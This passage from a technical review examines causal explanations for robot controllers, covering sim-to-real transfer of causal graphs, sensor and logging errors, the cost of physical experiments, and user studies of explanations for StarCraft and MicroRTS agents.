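A better test of the second premise would be to learn another graph from real data and compare its arrows with those of the graph learned in simulation. Castri and colleagues cite earlier work in which graphs learned separately in simulation and reality were consistent, though in a more limited scenario. They didn't repeat the comparison here, and their real recordings were hardly suitable for it. The time of day barely changes within two minutes, and the two events took place in different parts of the building, so the data can't separate the effects of time and place on crowds.

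### A crowd that comes to see the robot

If people walk over to look at the robot, its position affects crowd density, but the graph has no arrow from position to density. Refitting the density table can't add one, because the table has an entry for each combination of time and place but doesn't distinguish whether the robot is there.

This made-up example uses the planner's weights and ignores the battery. In it, curious people raise the crowd density by 0.3 people per square metre at every waypoint the robot visits.

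| Route | Length | Waypoints | Usual density at each | Cost expected by the planner | Cost with curious people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 m | 3 | 0.6 | 20 + 10 × 1.8 = 38 | 20 + 10 × 2.7 = 47 |
| Detour | 30 m | 6 | 0.1 | 30 + 10 × 0.6 = 36 | 30 + 10 × 2.4 = 54 |

The planner picks the detour because it predicts few people there, but the direct route would have been better. If the robot kept moving during the two-minute recording, it spent little time at any one waypoint, so the new table mostly contains the usual densities. If it stood still at one waypoint, the table records the curious crowd there as an effect of the time and place. A longer recording would make these averages more precise but would not fix either error.

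The missing arrow also makes the explanation misleading, because the graph implies that the corridor would have been just as crowded without the robot. An engineer might then reschedule the deliveries to avoid the crowd, which would not help if the crowd follows the robot to its new time slot.

PeopleFlow's warehouse could not have revealed this influence, because the simulator picks each worker's next destination from probabilities that depend on the hour. The influence also had little chance to appear at the staged events, where volunteers at the poster session stood in queues facing the walls and those at the buffet had food stations to visit. Castri and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows would have to be relearned if people behaved in new ways, such as deliberately blocking the robot. Friendly curiosity about the robot would also require relearning them.

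*Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the robot influences people, and estimates how much a particular action changes the outcome. An engineer can test which assumption holds by sending the robot to a few waypoints at random times and comparing the density of people there with the density at the same places and times of day when the robot is elsewhere. The difference may shrink as people get used to the robot, so the test needs repeating.

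If the arrow exists, someone has to add it to the graph. Castri and colleagues' 2023 proposal for a robot that relearns its graph could help only if the fixed list of variables includes whether the robot is present. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) also concerns adapting causal models online on a real robot.

### Which pedestrians influence one another?

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, transferred something weaker than a graph. Their network predicts a pedestrian's path over the next 12 time steps, and they wanted it to learn which neighbours influence that path. They defined a neighbour's effect as the average distance between the path the pedestrian takes with everyone present and the path they would take without that neighbour.

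Nobody can replay a real scene with one person missing, so Rahimi and colleagues measured the effects of neighbours in a simulator whose pedestrians steer to avoid collisions. Some effects were indirect, as when an elderly man makes a second pedestrian change course, which forces a third to slow down. Existing prediction networks tested on the simulated scenes underestimated the effects of neighbours, especially the indirect ones.

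They then trained a network on two tasks at once:

loss = error on real paths + α × ranking error in simulation,

where α sets the weight of the second task. The ranking error is low if removing a more influential neighbour changes the network's internal representation of the scene more than removing a less influential one does. Only the order of the effects has to carry over to the real world, not their size.

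The table shows the average error in metres on ETH-UCY, a set of recordings of real pedestrians.

| Share of real data used | Real data only | Simulated paths added | Causal ranking added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.499 |
| 100% | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.494 |

The ranking reduced the error by 4% to 5%. With a quarter of the real data, the network did about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. When Rahimi and colleagues used the simulator itself to predict the real paths, its average error was 1.28 m. A simulator that predicts real paths poorly can therefore still supply useful information about who influences whom, as the structural invariance argument suggests.

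The support is indirect, though, because nobody knows the true effects among the real pedestrians. The second task might have helped for some other reason, such as preventing the network from fitting the real data too closely. Training another network on randomly shuffled rankings would test that.

The simulator's rules could also omit real influences. Its pedestrians have a 210-degree field of view, so someone directly behind them usually has no direct effect on them. Real people may well walk faster when they hear a robot behind them. If so, the simulated rankings would train the network to underestimate that influence.

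### What does a robot arm need to observe?

The controller in *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) was a neural network trained with RL, unlike the TIAGo's planner. One task was to stack one block on another with eight more blocks nearby. Seven numbers describe each block's position, rotation, height and colour, so the ten blocks give 70 possible inputs.

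To find out which inputs matter, the program first finds a motion that works for one arrangement in a simple simulator. It then changes one input at a time and repeats the same motion. If the motion fails, that input matters. Only five inputs mattered: the two horizontal coordinates of each of the two blocks and the height of the lower one. The program also identified which inputs affect each part of the motion. The height of the lower block, for instance, affects only how far up the arm has to move.

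Lee and colleagues trained networks with these inputs in the simple simulator, then tested each type ten times on a real arm without further training. The middle column shows how many attempts ended with the block within about half a block's width of the target.

| Controller | Close enough | Block stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Network with all 70 inputs | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Network with the five relevant inputs | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
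| Separate network for each part of the motion | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Known correct solution | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Leaving out irrelevant inputs seems to have helped a lot. It also makes it certain that a network without a colour input can't respond to colour in any building, which a graph fitted to a network after training can't guarantee. But even the best networks failed in four attempts out of ten, while the correct solution never failed, so having the right inputs didn't ensure that a network learned the right motion.

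The method also assumes that the simulator includes everything that varies in the real task. In Lee and colleagues' second task, opening a crate, the simple simulator modelled the crate's geometry but no forces, so the program could not select stiffness as one of its six inputs. When they moved the networks to a more realistic simulator, the network with the selected inputs needed about 3 rounds of further training for a light crate and 16 for a stiff one.

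Splitting the network by part of the motion had worked best for the blocks, but it did worse than an ordinary network on the light crate. The separate networks needed about 9 rounds, while an ordinary network with all 80 inputs needed 4. Using structure from a simulator that is too simple can be worse than using no structure.

### Randomising the simulator

The arrows don't have to be identical in every setting if the graph allows for the differences. In Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, an agent learns from several versions of an environment at once. All versions share one graph, and a short list of numbers, θ_k, describes what is special about version *k*:

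next value of sᵢ = fᵢ(parents of sᵢ, θ_k, noise).

The shared graph includes an arrow even if it exists in only one version, and θ_k can switch it off in the others. The policy takes the relevant parts of θ_k as inputs. In a new setting, the program estimates θ_k from a few samples and does not change the policy's weights.

Huang and colleagues prove that the graph's arrows can be identified from data when the states are fully observed and the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. They collected their data with random actions, which avoids the cancellation that good controllers cause.

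Tests of the method used CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 50 samples from each new setting. When the new gravity was within the range used in training, the average score was 2,218, or 89% of the score of an agent trained entirely in the new setting. Outside that range, it was 508, or 73%. Without the graph, the scores were 1,941 and 440, respectively. These tests changed the strength of gravity but not the graph's arrows, so they don't show that the method can handle an arrow that appears or disappears. None of them used a physical robot.

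The idea could still help with the curious crowd. If the designers simulated one event where people approach the robot and another where they don't, the shared graph would include an arrow from the robot to crowd density. They would then only have to estimate the arrow's strength, which might be zero, from a short real recording. The robot would need to visit enough waypoints during the recording for them to tell the two cases apart.

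Engineers already randomise simulator settings to make policies robust, a practice called domain randomisation. In *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), the user of a simulated robot can intervene on all the causal variables, including the masses, sizes and colours of objects. Engineers can use the same kind of variation to check a graph, by repeating an intervention under many settings and recording whether the effect persists. If it does, the explanation doesn't depend on knowing the exact real-world values of those settings.

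The result depends on the range of settings. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and starts braking one metre from a person who is standing still. Its stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8).

With a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.8, the robot stops in 0.14 to 0.38 metres, before it reaches the person. On an oily floor with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs 1.15 metres and hits them. An engineer who randomised friction only between 0.3 and 0.8 would find that friction has no effect on collisions, even though low friction causes the collision on the oily floor.

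Randomising the simulator's numbers also can't reveal an influence missing from its equations. Simulated people at a buffet won't come to look at the robot unless a designer has written that behaviour, however widely the designer varies the number of people. But a designer can add a suspected influence and see whether the robot's best route changes. This shows which missing arrows in the graph would matter, so engineers know what to look for in the building.

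### Situations the simulator rarely produced

Like a graph of the environment, an explanation of the policy itself may not hold on the real robot, even though the same network runs there and in the simulator. Engineers usually fit and check the explanation on situations that came up in simulation, and the real robot will meet a different mix.

Suppose a surrogate predicts the policy's action correctly 99.9% of the time when people keep their distance and 55% of the time when someone steps close. If people step close in 2% of simulated situations, its overall accuracy is

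0.98 × 99.9% + 0.02 × 55% ≈ 99%.

If they step close in 30% of real situations, its accuracy falls to

0.70 × 99.9% + 0.30 × 55% ≈ 86%,

although neither the policy nor the surrogate has changed. The robot's own behaviour can make the difference larger. If its real brakes respond a little late, it ends up closer to people than it did in simulation, and then has to act on scanner readings that were rare there.

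Lee and colleagues' experiments with coloured blocks show how much a policy can change in unfamiliar situations. They trained ten networks of each type using only half of the possible colours, then tested them in a more realistic simulator without further training. Four of the ordinary networks solved the task with familiar colours, but none did with the other half. Among the networks with five inputs, seven succeeded with familiar colours and six with unfamiliar ones. Colour is irrelevant to stacking blocks, but the ordinary networks' behaviour depended on it. A surrogate that left out colour might have matched them well on the familiar half without revealing this dependence.

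An engineer can check a surrogate for this problem without new experiments on the robot. They feed the observations the robot recorded in the building to both the policy and the surrogate, and count how often the two choose different actions. If the actions often differ when people are close, the engineer can refit the surrogate with more observations from those situations.

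## What makes causal explanation hard on a physical robot?

An engineer can compare a surrogate with the policy using only the observations the robot recorded. A causal graph also needs variables, and a robot's sensors supply few of them directly. A camera produces a grid of colour values, and a laser scanner produces a cloud of points. A perception program has to estimate quantities such as "distance to the nearest person" from these readings, and its estimates are sometimes wrong.

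### When the obstacle detector makes mistakes

For the delivery robot, adjusting for obstacles lowered the estimated rate of high battery drain at slow speed from 67.5% to the correct 45%. That worked because the log recorded every obstacle. Suppose the log instead came from a detector that reports 80% of real obstacles and falsely reports one on 10% of clear runs. The table shows the expected results for 200 slow runs out of 1,000.

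| Slow runs | Obstacle present | No obstacle | High drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports an obstacle | 120 | 5 | 78% |
| Detector reports nothing | 30 | 45 | 50% |

The detector reports an obstacle on 31% of all runs, so the adjustment formula gives 0.31 × 0.78 + 0.69 × 0.50, or about 59%. More than half of the bias remains because each row mixes runs with and without obstacles, and recording more runs would not remove it.

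Lee and colleagues' introduction to causal inference for human–robot interaction shows how to correct for this if the detector's error rates are known. The detector reports an obstacle on 125 of the 200 slow runs, or 62.5%. If the true share of slow runs with an obstacle is x, then 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.625, so x is 75%. Applying the same step to all runs and to the runs with high drain recovers the correct 45%. To find the error rates, someone has to check a sample of runs by hand or with a better sensor.

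The correction assumes that the detector makes the same errors at every speed. Images from a moving camera may blur, so suppose the detector finds only 60% of obstacles at normal speed. An engineer who uses 80% at every speed would get 43%. In this example, even a rough estimate of the error rates is much better than none.

Sensor errors can also be larger in one direction than another. *COBRA-PPM* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that stacks blocks. In simulation, its estimates of a block's position had a standard deviation of 0.91 cm roughly along the camera's line of sight, but only 0.22 and 0.28 cm in the other two directions, and the errors along the line of sight did not average zero. The paper's model uses the same zero-mean error of 0.47 cm in all three directions, which the paper says hardly affected performance. This may be good enough for choosing where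 to put a block, but it is less suitable for explaining why a particular tower fell, because the error that toppled it may have been almost entirely along the line of sight.

### Policies that act from camera images

Some policies have no separate perception program. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs a robot's movements. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. An arrow in a causal graph from one of these values to a motor command might be correct, but nobody could use it as an explanation.

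Suppose someone tells an arm with such a model to put the red cup on the shelf. An engineer who wants to know what the cup's colour does can intervene in several places:

- **The scene.** Replace the red cup with a blue one of the same shape. The variable has a clear meaning, but someone has to set up the scene again for every test.
- **The image.** Recolour the cup in recorded images and feed them to the network. This is quick and the arm need not move, but a careless edit may produce an image that no camera would, as Atrey and colleagues objected about blurred patches.
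- **The network's internal features.** Run the network on the red cup and on the blue one. Then copy part of its internal activity from the first run into the second and see whether the movement changes.

Only the last one tests a claim about how the network computes its movements. In a hypothetical result, the arm reaches for the cup in 90% of the images with a red cup and 30% of those with a blue one. Copying one group of features from the red-cup runs into the blue-cup runs raises the blue-cup rate from 30% to 50%. Colour therefore affects the reach, and those features can restore 20 of the 60 percentage points separating the two rates. The engineer can draw an arrow from colour to the features, another from the features to the reach, and a third directly from colour to the reach for the effect that doesn't pass through those features.

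The engineer had to choose the variables and test each arrow to produce this small causal graph, since the intervention alone wasn't enough. With ten scene variables and 20 groups of features in a fixed order, there would be 420 possible arrows. The label "colour" may also be wrong, since the same features might respond to any bright object. Testing them with a red box and a yellow cup would help determine whether they do.

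Tests on recorded images are easy to run, but they show only the arm's next movement. Whether the cup ends up on the shelf also depends on later images, which change once the arm moves differently, so testing that requires a simulator or the real arm.

A designer can avoid part of the problem by giving the policy a short list of named inputs. *Exploring Causality for HRI* (Spitale, Babu and colleagues, 2025) studied a talking robot whose policy receives 11 numbers, including how long the person spoke and whether a recognition program detected signs of discomfort. An engineer can change one of these numbers and see whether the policy chooses a different action. The recognition program still makes mistakes, but the engineer can measure them because they are errors in a named variable.

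### Which robot braked first?

Once the variables have names, their events must be logged in the right order, which can fail when each robot uses its own clock. Suppose robot A brakes, robot B brakes in response 100 milliseconds later, and B's clock is 150 milliseconds behind A's. The log then shows B braking 50 milliseconds before A. An algorithm that allows arrows only from earlier to later events can draw an arrow from B to A, but not the correct one from A to B.

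Collecting more data would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, because the clocks differ in the same way on every run. An engineer can measure the difference by flashing a lamp that both cameras can see and comparing the time stamps. They have to repeat this regularly, because clocks that drift apart by 20 microseconds every second will differ by 150 milliseconds after just over two hours.

A single robot can also log events in the wrong order. Suppose its perception program takes 120 milliseconds to find a person in an image, and the log records the time when the program finishes. If the laser scanner triggers a halt within 20 milliseconds, the halt appears in the log at least 100 milliseconds before the detection. Recording when each sensor took its reading fixes this.

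Slow logging can leave a robot out of the explanation. For example, robots A, B and C might be driving in a line. A brakes very briefly, B does the same in response 100 milliseconds later, and C responds to B after another 100 milliseconds. If the log has one reading every 200 milliseconds, a reading that records A braking is followed by one that records C braking, and the log misses B's braking in between. The graph would then have an arrow from A to C and none through B. An engineer who removed B from the line would wrongly expect C to respond to A as before.

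Faster logging reveals the order of events, but it also gives the algorithm more possible arrows to search. For the eight warehouse robots, allowing delays of up to two seconds increases the number of possible arrows from 6,400 to 128,000 at ten readings a second, and to 1.28 million at 100. In their 2023 proposal for a robot that relearns its graph, Castri and colleagues warn that limited computing power and memory could make the analysis slow and leave it with too little data.

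*Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* describes ROS-Causal as a tool that collects data from the robot's own sensors and runs causal discovery on board. Using one robot's sensors avoids comparing clocks between robots, but those sensors can detect only another robot's movements, not its commands. Because the tool analyses sensor data, it doesn't require a learned controller.

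### What a physical experiment costs

An experiment can determine the direction of a causal arrow even when the clocks are wrong. If an engineer makes A brake at random and B then brakes more often, A's braking affects B's. Randomly shifting the actions works for the same reason. On a physical robot, however, every trial takes time, wears the parts and may cause a collision.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a change raises a robot's failure rate from 5% to 10%. The usual approximation for the number of trials in each condition is

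n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 430 trials in each condition. At two minutes a trial, the experiment takes 29 hours and produces about 65 failures.

Rarer failures take much longer to study. Telling a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 4,670 trials in each condition, or 311 hours in total. The experiment can be shorter if it measures something that varies on every run, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person. If the change shifts that distance by half a standard deviation, 63 trials in each condition are enough, which takes about four hours. But a smaller average distance doesn't always mean more collisions, so this experiment doesn't directly measure the effect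 on the collision rate.

The robot also changes during the experiment. If an engineer runs all the trials of one condition before starting the other, the effect of tyre wear may look like an effect of the second condition. Mixing the trials of both conditions in random order prevents this.

Safety systems can block the change an engineer is trying to test. Suppose the engineer tests a higher speed, and a safety system blocks it on 40% of trials because someone is close. If the change has no effect on those trials and would raise the failure rate by five points on the others, it raises the overall rate from 5% to 8%. Detecting that takes about 1,060 trials in each condition, instead of the 430 needed if no trials were blocked. Leaving out the blocked trials would be worse, because it would compare fast trials with nobody close by to normal-speed trials that include people close by. The engineer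 should compare all trials by the speed assigned, including the blocked ones, and also record what the robot actually did.

A short experiment is more informative when combined with an ordinary log. For the line-following robot, the log determined the difference between two effects, so an experiment only had to measure one of them. *TCD-Arena* (2026), which tests how well causal discovery methods for time series perform when their assumptions fail, cites CAnDOIT, a 2024 method by Castri, Mghames and colleagues. CAnDOIT learns a graph from observational and interventional time series together, whether or not the controller that produced them was learned.

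### Why did the cube fall?

Because physical trials are slow, *Why did I fail?* used a simulator to learn why stacked cubes fall and used physical robots only to check the result. The simulation contained 20,000 attempts, which at two minutes each would take a physical robot about 28 days of non-stop work. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro randomly varied the upper cube's horizontal position, the height of the drop and the colours of both cubes. The learned graph had arrows to success from the position and the height, but none from the colours.

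The program explains a failure by looking for the smallest change that would probably have prevented it. It divides each variable's range into intervals and changes the values step by step until the predicted chance of success exceeds 80%. In one example, a cube that is 1.5 cm off centre and dropped from 5 cm has a 58% chance of staying on. Lowering the drop by one interval raises this to 91%, so the explanation is that the cube was stacked too high. Moving the cube one interval towards the centre would also have been enough, so the explanation the user gets depends on which change the program tries first.

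For the physical test, two robots each made 180 attempts, five at each of 36 combinations of position and height. One robot had a gripper and the other a suction cup. The model's predictions scored 71% against the results for one robot and 69% for the other. In a second task, a robot dropped a ball into containers 135 times, and the predictions scored 72%.

These scores measure how closely predicted success rates match observed ones, not the share of explanations that were right. The observed rates are also very rough, with only five attempts per combination. If the score is 100% minus the average difference, as Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro seem to mean, even a perfect model would score only about 81% wherever the true chance of success is 50%, so some of the mismatch is probably due to chance. They did not report testing whether the suggested corrections would have prevented real failures.

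The ball task also shows the limits of randomising in a simulator. The program changed each container's height and width together, so among containers of one type the data can't separate the effect of being too narrow from being too tall. The algorithm left four arrows without a direction, and the researchers directed them by hand.

Position errors would make the explanations less reliable in ordinary use. The experimenters chose the offsets in the trials, but a working robot would have to estimate them. The intervals for horizontal position are 1.2 cm wide, so with random errors as large as the 0.91 cm in *COBRA-PPM*, a robot would put a cube in the wrong interval about half the time, even if the cube was exactly in the middle of the right one.

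The explanation "too far to the left" also leaves open why the arm released the cube there. The graph begins with the cube's position, so it can't distinguish a badly calibrated camera from a bad decision by a policy. In a follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro trace failures back to earlier actions and search for corrections before the robot fails. This would help if, for example, the third cube in a tower fell because the second was crooked.

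### Simulating a placement before making it

The robot in *COBRA-PPM* uses its causal model to choose actions. It evaluates 25 positions for the next block. For each one, a physics simulator places the block 50 times with random errors in sensing and movement, and the program estimates how likely the tower is to stay up. The robot then aims for the middle of the positions where the tower has at least an 80% chance of staying up.

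In a more detailed simulation, the robot made ten attempts from each of 50 starting towers. It succeeded 94.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% when it always aimed for the centre of the top block. This shows that simulating the physics beats a simple rule, but it doesn't show that the causal graph contributed anything beyond the simulator. Cannizzaro and colleagues also ran the system on a physical Toyota service robot without adjusting any settings, but they present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

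This robot's choice of position is fairly easy to explain, because the program computed the predicted probabilities that decided it. A neural policy trained to imitate those choices would not provide these probabilities. Explaining why a tower fell is harder, and Cannizzaro and colleagues leave counterfactual explanations to future work. Their single figure for placement error would need to be revisited first, because it is 1.57 cm in every direction, while the measured errors were 2.77 cm in one horizontal direction and 0.15 cm vertically.

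### How competent does the robot look?

A robot can also fail by looking incompetent to the people around it. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) modelled this for a robot that leads a person through a warehouse in virtual reality. Sixty people followed the robot and rated its competence. The researchers considered their 2,964 eight-second recordings too few to learn the graph's arrows from, so they drew the graph by hand. In it, the robot's movement and rotation affect its perceived competence.

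The model correctly predicted whether a new person would give a high or low rating 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a standard method without a causal graph. When the model predicted a low rating, a program searched for the most similar motion with at least a 90% predicted chance of a high rating. The researchers then made videos of the original and altered motions in 20 situations and showed them to 80 other people, who each rated ten of the situations.

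| Prediction for the original motion | Average rating of original | Average rating of altered motion |
|---|---|---|
| Low, and the follower's rating was low | 1.96 out of 5 | 3.59 out of 5 |
| Low, but the follower's rating was high | 2.69 out of 5 | 3.42 out of 5 |

This is better evidence than a prediction score, because the researchers changed the motion and measured the result. For the first row, the rise of 1.63 points is more informative than the 83% improvement they report, because the percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. The same ratings shifted to a scale from 0 to 4 would give an improvement of 170%.

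The videos kept the follower's original movements, so they don't show how a person would have responded to the new motion. The graph also leaves out walls and pedestrians, which can affect both how the robot moves and how competent it looks. The model may give a low competence rating to a robot that turns away from its goal to get around a wall. In one of the 20 situations, the altered motion took the robot towards a wall. Diehl and colleagues suggest combining the model with a motion planner that takes obstacles into account, which seems essential before anyone tries the model on a physical robot.

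### Learned policies on physical robots

These studies mostly explain something other than a learned policy, as the following table shows. The table includes the study in which Castri and colleagues transferred a causal graph from simulated crowds to a TIAGo robot.

| Study | Physical test | What chose the robot's actions | What the graph describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why did I fail?* | 495 trials | Experimenters set the offsets; no learned controller described | Effects of position, height and container on success |
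| Cannizzaro and colleagues | Demonstration without a success rate | Search using a physics simulator | Effect of a placement on the tower |
| Castri and colleagues (TIAGo) | Four runs | Route planner | Crowds, speed and battery use |
| Diehl and colleagues | None | Controller not described | Effect of motion on people's opinions |
| Spitale and colleagues | 17 people over four weeks | Dialogue policy trained with RL | People's faces and voices, and the reward |

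This fits the review by Marfil and colleagues, who found that much of the research on explanation in robots concerns planning. Only one of the nine approaches they list as typical is for explaining black-box models.

The exception in the table is the talking robot, which led positive psychology exercises at a company. Its policy chose whether to ask a follow-up question, summarise what the person had said or start a new topic. The reward depended on how long people spoke and how positive their faces looked. Spitale and colleagues applied FCI, the discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, to 30 random samples of the conversation data and kept the links that most samples supported.

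Few arrows in the resulting graph had a definite direction, which the paper attributes to hidden causes such as a person's mood. The graph linked the length of people's speech to the reward, but the reward's definition already included speech length. The graph didn't include the robot's choices, so it can't explain why the robot asked a question. Changing the policy's 11 inputs one at a time in the recorded conversations would be a direct way to find out, without new sessions.

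None of these studies explains learned policies on several physical robots acting together. The two robots that stacked cubes worked separately. With several robots, an engineer would have to account for differences between the robots' clocks and test combinations of policies. Suppose two robots fail on 10% of trials when both have new software, and on 5% with any other combination of old and new software. To detect that the two updates interact, the engineer would need about 730 trials of each of the four combinations, or 97 hours at two minutes a trial. Testing all 28 pairs among eight robots, one pair at a time, would take 114 days of continuous running. The engineer would have to use simulations and ordinary logs to decide which pairs are worth testing.

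## How can one tell whether an explanation is true and useful?

An engineer who uses a causal graph to choose which experiments to run first needs a reason to trust it. Researchers use four kinds of test, and a graph can do well on one and badly on another. In the table, a new intervention is one that was not used to fit the graph.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
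| Predict the policy's next action | The explanation matches the policy in situations like the recorded ones | Which inputs the policy responds to |
| Predict the result of a new intervention | The arrows involved give the right effect under the tested conditions | All other arrows, and what would have happened on one past run |
| Match a known true graph | The method can find the right arrows in that system | Whether it finds them on a robot whose true graph nobody knows |
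| Help people | People do a particular task better with the explanation | Whether the explanation is true |

### Two sensors that agree

Suppose a warehouse robot measures the distance ahead with a laser scanner and a depth camera. Its policy halts the robot when the laser reads less than one metre and does not use the camera. The two readings nearly always agree. The logging program saves each laser reading half a second late, so in the log the camera readings match the halts slightly better than the laser readings do.

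An engineer compares two graphs, one with an arrow from the camera to the halt and one with an arrow from the laser to the halt. The engineer then feeds readings to the policy by hand, setting each sensor's reading to either 0.5 or 3 metres and running 25 trials for each of the four combinations.

| Graph | Correct on 1,000 logged moments | Correct on 100 trials set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Camera → halt | 985 | 50 |
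| Laser → halt | 970 | 100 |

The wrong graph fits the log better than the correct one, and a longer log would only make that result more certain. In the trials, the wrong graph does no better than chance, because its predictions are correct only when the camera and scanner readings happen to match. A company that relied on this graph would respond to false halts by cleaning the camera and would leave the dirt on the scanner. The trials that show which graph is correct are easy to run, since the engineer can run the policy on a computer without moving the robot.

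### Predicting a new intervention

A program can adjust a graph's numbers until the graph reproduces the results of the interventions it was fitted to, so a fair test needs a different intervention and a prediction written down beforehand. Predicting only whether a quantity will rise or fall is a weak test, because a guess is right half the time. Getting at least nine of ten such predictions right would be fairly convincing, since guessing would do that only about 1% of the time.

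Zhang and colleagues describe one check of this kind for CausalXRL. Their graph for one moment in MicroRTS had a negative arrow from blue Heavies to red Heavies. When they simulated blue producing more Heavies, a blue Heavy destroyed a red one. But anyone who had read the rules would expect this, because a Heavy's attack does 4 points of damage and a Heavy has 4 hit points. One game also can't show whether red ended up with fewer Heavies than it would otherwise have had. To test that, they could start many games from the same state, give blue an extra Heavy in half of them, and compare the average numbers of red Heavies.

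### Systems with a known graph

When researchers build the system themselves, they can compare a learned graph with the true one. *TabCausal* (2026) introduces 100 artificial scenarios, each with a known graph, from 10 subject areas. The variables have meaningful names, which makes a method's mistakes easier to interpret. A language model drafted the scenarios under human-written rules, and a program turned the drafts into SCMs. Each scenario has one table of observations and another that includes interventions. The tables are useful for testing causal discovery, but they don't contain a policy that reacts to its surroundings.

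*The Causal Chambers* (2024) presents physical devices that have known causal graphs and that researchers can intervene on. One of them, a light tunnel, has 38 variables and 57 arrows in its standard configuration. Of the 1,406 ordered pairs of variables, 1,349 have no arrow, so a program that drew no arrows at all would be right about 96% of the pairs. A fair score has to include, separately, the share of true arrows that the program found and the share of its arrows that are true.

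One can also easily get a partly known graph for a policy by cutting off some inputs before training. The block-stacking networks with five inputs, for example, can't respond to colour. If an explanation method draws an arrow from colour to the action of such a network, the arrow is wrong as a claim about the policy.

### A benchmark for several robots

CausalWorld has one simulated robot, and the chambers have no policies. A benchmark for teams of robots would need more:

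- policies with known inputs, some written by hand and some trained with particular inputs cut off
- pairs of sensors that agree in ordinary driving, and a speed controller good enough to hide its own effect
- private observations that researchers can include in the log or leave out
- partners that researchers can freeze, swap or leave to learn
- the results of interventions on one robot and on two robots at once, kept secret until everyone has submitted a graph
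- stored random numbers, so that researchers can compute the true effect of one robot's action through another's response.

The hardware counterpart would run the same task on small robots with synchronised clocks. Its designers should check the main arrows by intervening on the robots, and add at least one influence that the simulator lacks. For example, two robots could share a power supply, so that one slows down when the other accelerates. A method that reuses its graph from the simulator unchanged would miss that arrow. The designers would still be less certain of the hardware's true graph than of the simulator's, because they might overlook an influence they didn't add.

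### Predicting a StarCraft agent

None of these tests shows whether a person can use the explanation. Researchers usually test this by letting people study an agent's behaviour and then asking them what the agent will do next.

For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. The first group got no explanation, the second read which variables were relevant to each action, the third read explanations from the action influence model, and the fourth read a more detailed version of those explanations. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

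| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations learned very little. The causal group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The causal group answered about 5.5 of 8 questions correctly, and the group without explanations about 4.2. The comparison with relevant variables is more informative because both groups had text and a diagram to study. The detailed version was not significantly better than either alternative.

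Madumal and colleagues chose clips that people could work out from the causal chains they had already seen, so the study doesn't show what happens when the graph is wrong about the agent. Causal explanations had no significant effect on trust or on how well people felt they understood the agent.

The follow-up study in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* involved 90 people and three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person saw all three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. The table shows the share of correct answers, with 30 people in every cell.

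| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an opponent | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives 50% for causal explanations in the fighting scenario, but its test statistics fit 53%.)

This evidence for causal explanations is weaker than the 2019 study's. Causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and only in a test that treats all 120 answers as independent (p = 0.019). A test on each person's score seems more appropriate, because one person's answers are related, and it gives p = 0.056.

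Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than causal explanations only in the building scenario. There, participants answered "What would you do next?" instead of saying what the agent would do. A distal explanation names a later action that the current one makes possible, so it may have worked partly as a hint about how to help.

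### Eight experts and CausalXRL

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL with eight experienced strategy game players. The players predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, and got 8 of 8 predictions right with the local causal graphs and 4 of 8 without them. The questions were different in each condition.

The experts could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, a form of feature attribution, only in the condition without the graph. The result could mean that the graph helped, that the SHAP values confused people, or both. The study was also very small. If each expert answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four experts did better with the graph and none did worse. A split that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical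 comparisons.

One question was how the agent would respond to an enemy that was building Heavies, and the options included building a Barracks and then Ranged units. The local graphs contain chains like this, so an expert could read an answer from the graph. That is a reasonable use of a graph, but it doesn't show that the expert understood the agent well enough to predict its actions without one.

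### Explaining a team

Boggess and colleagues ran two studies of their explanations for robots that act separately. Each participant used both the new method and a baseline that treated each robot on its own.

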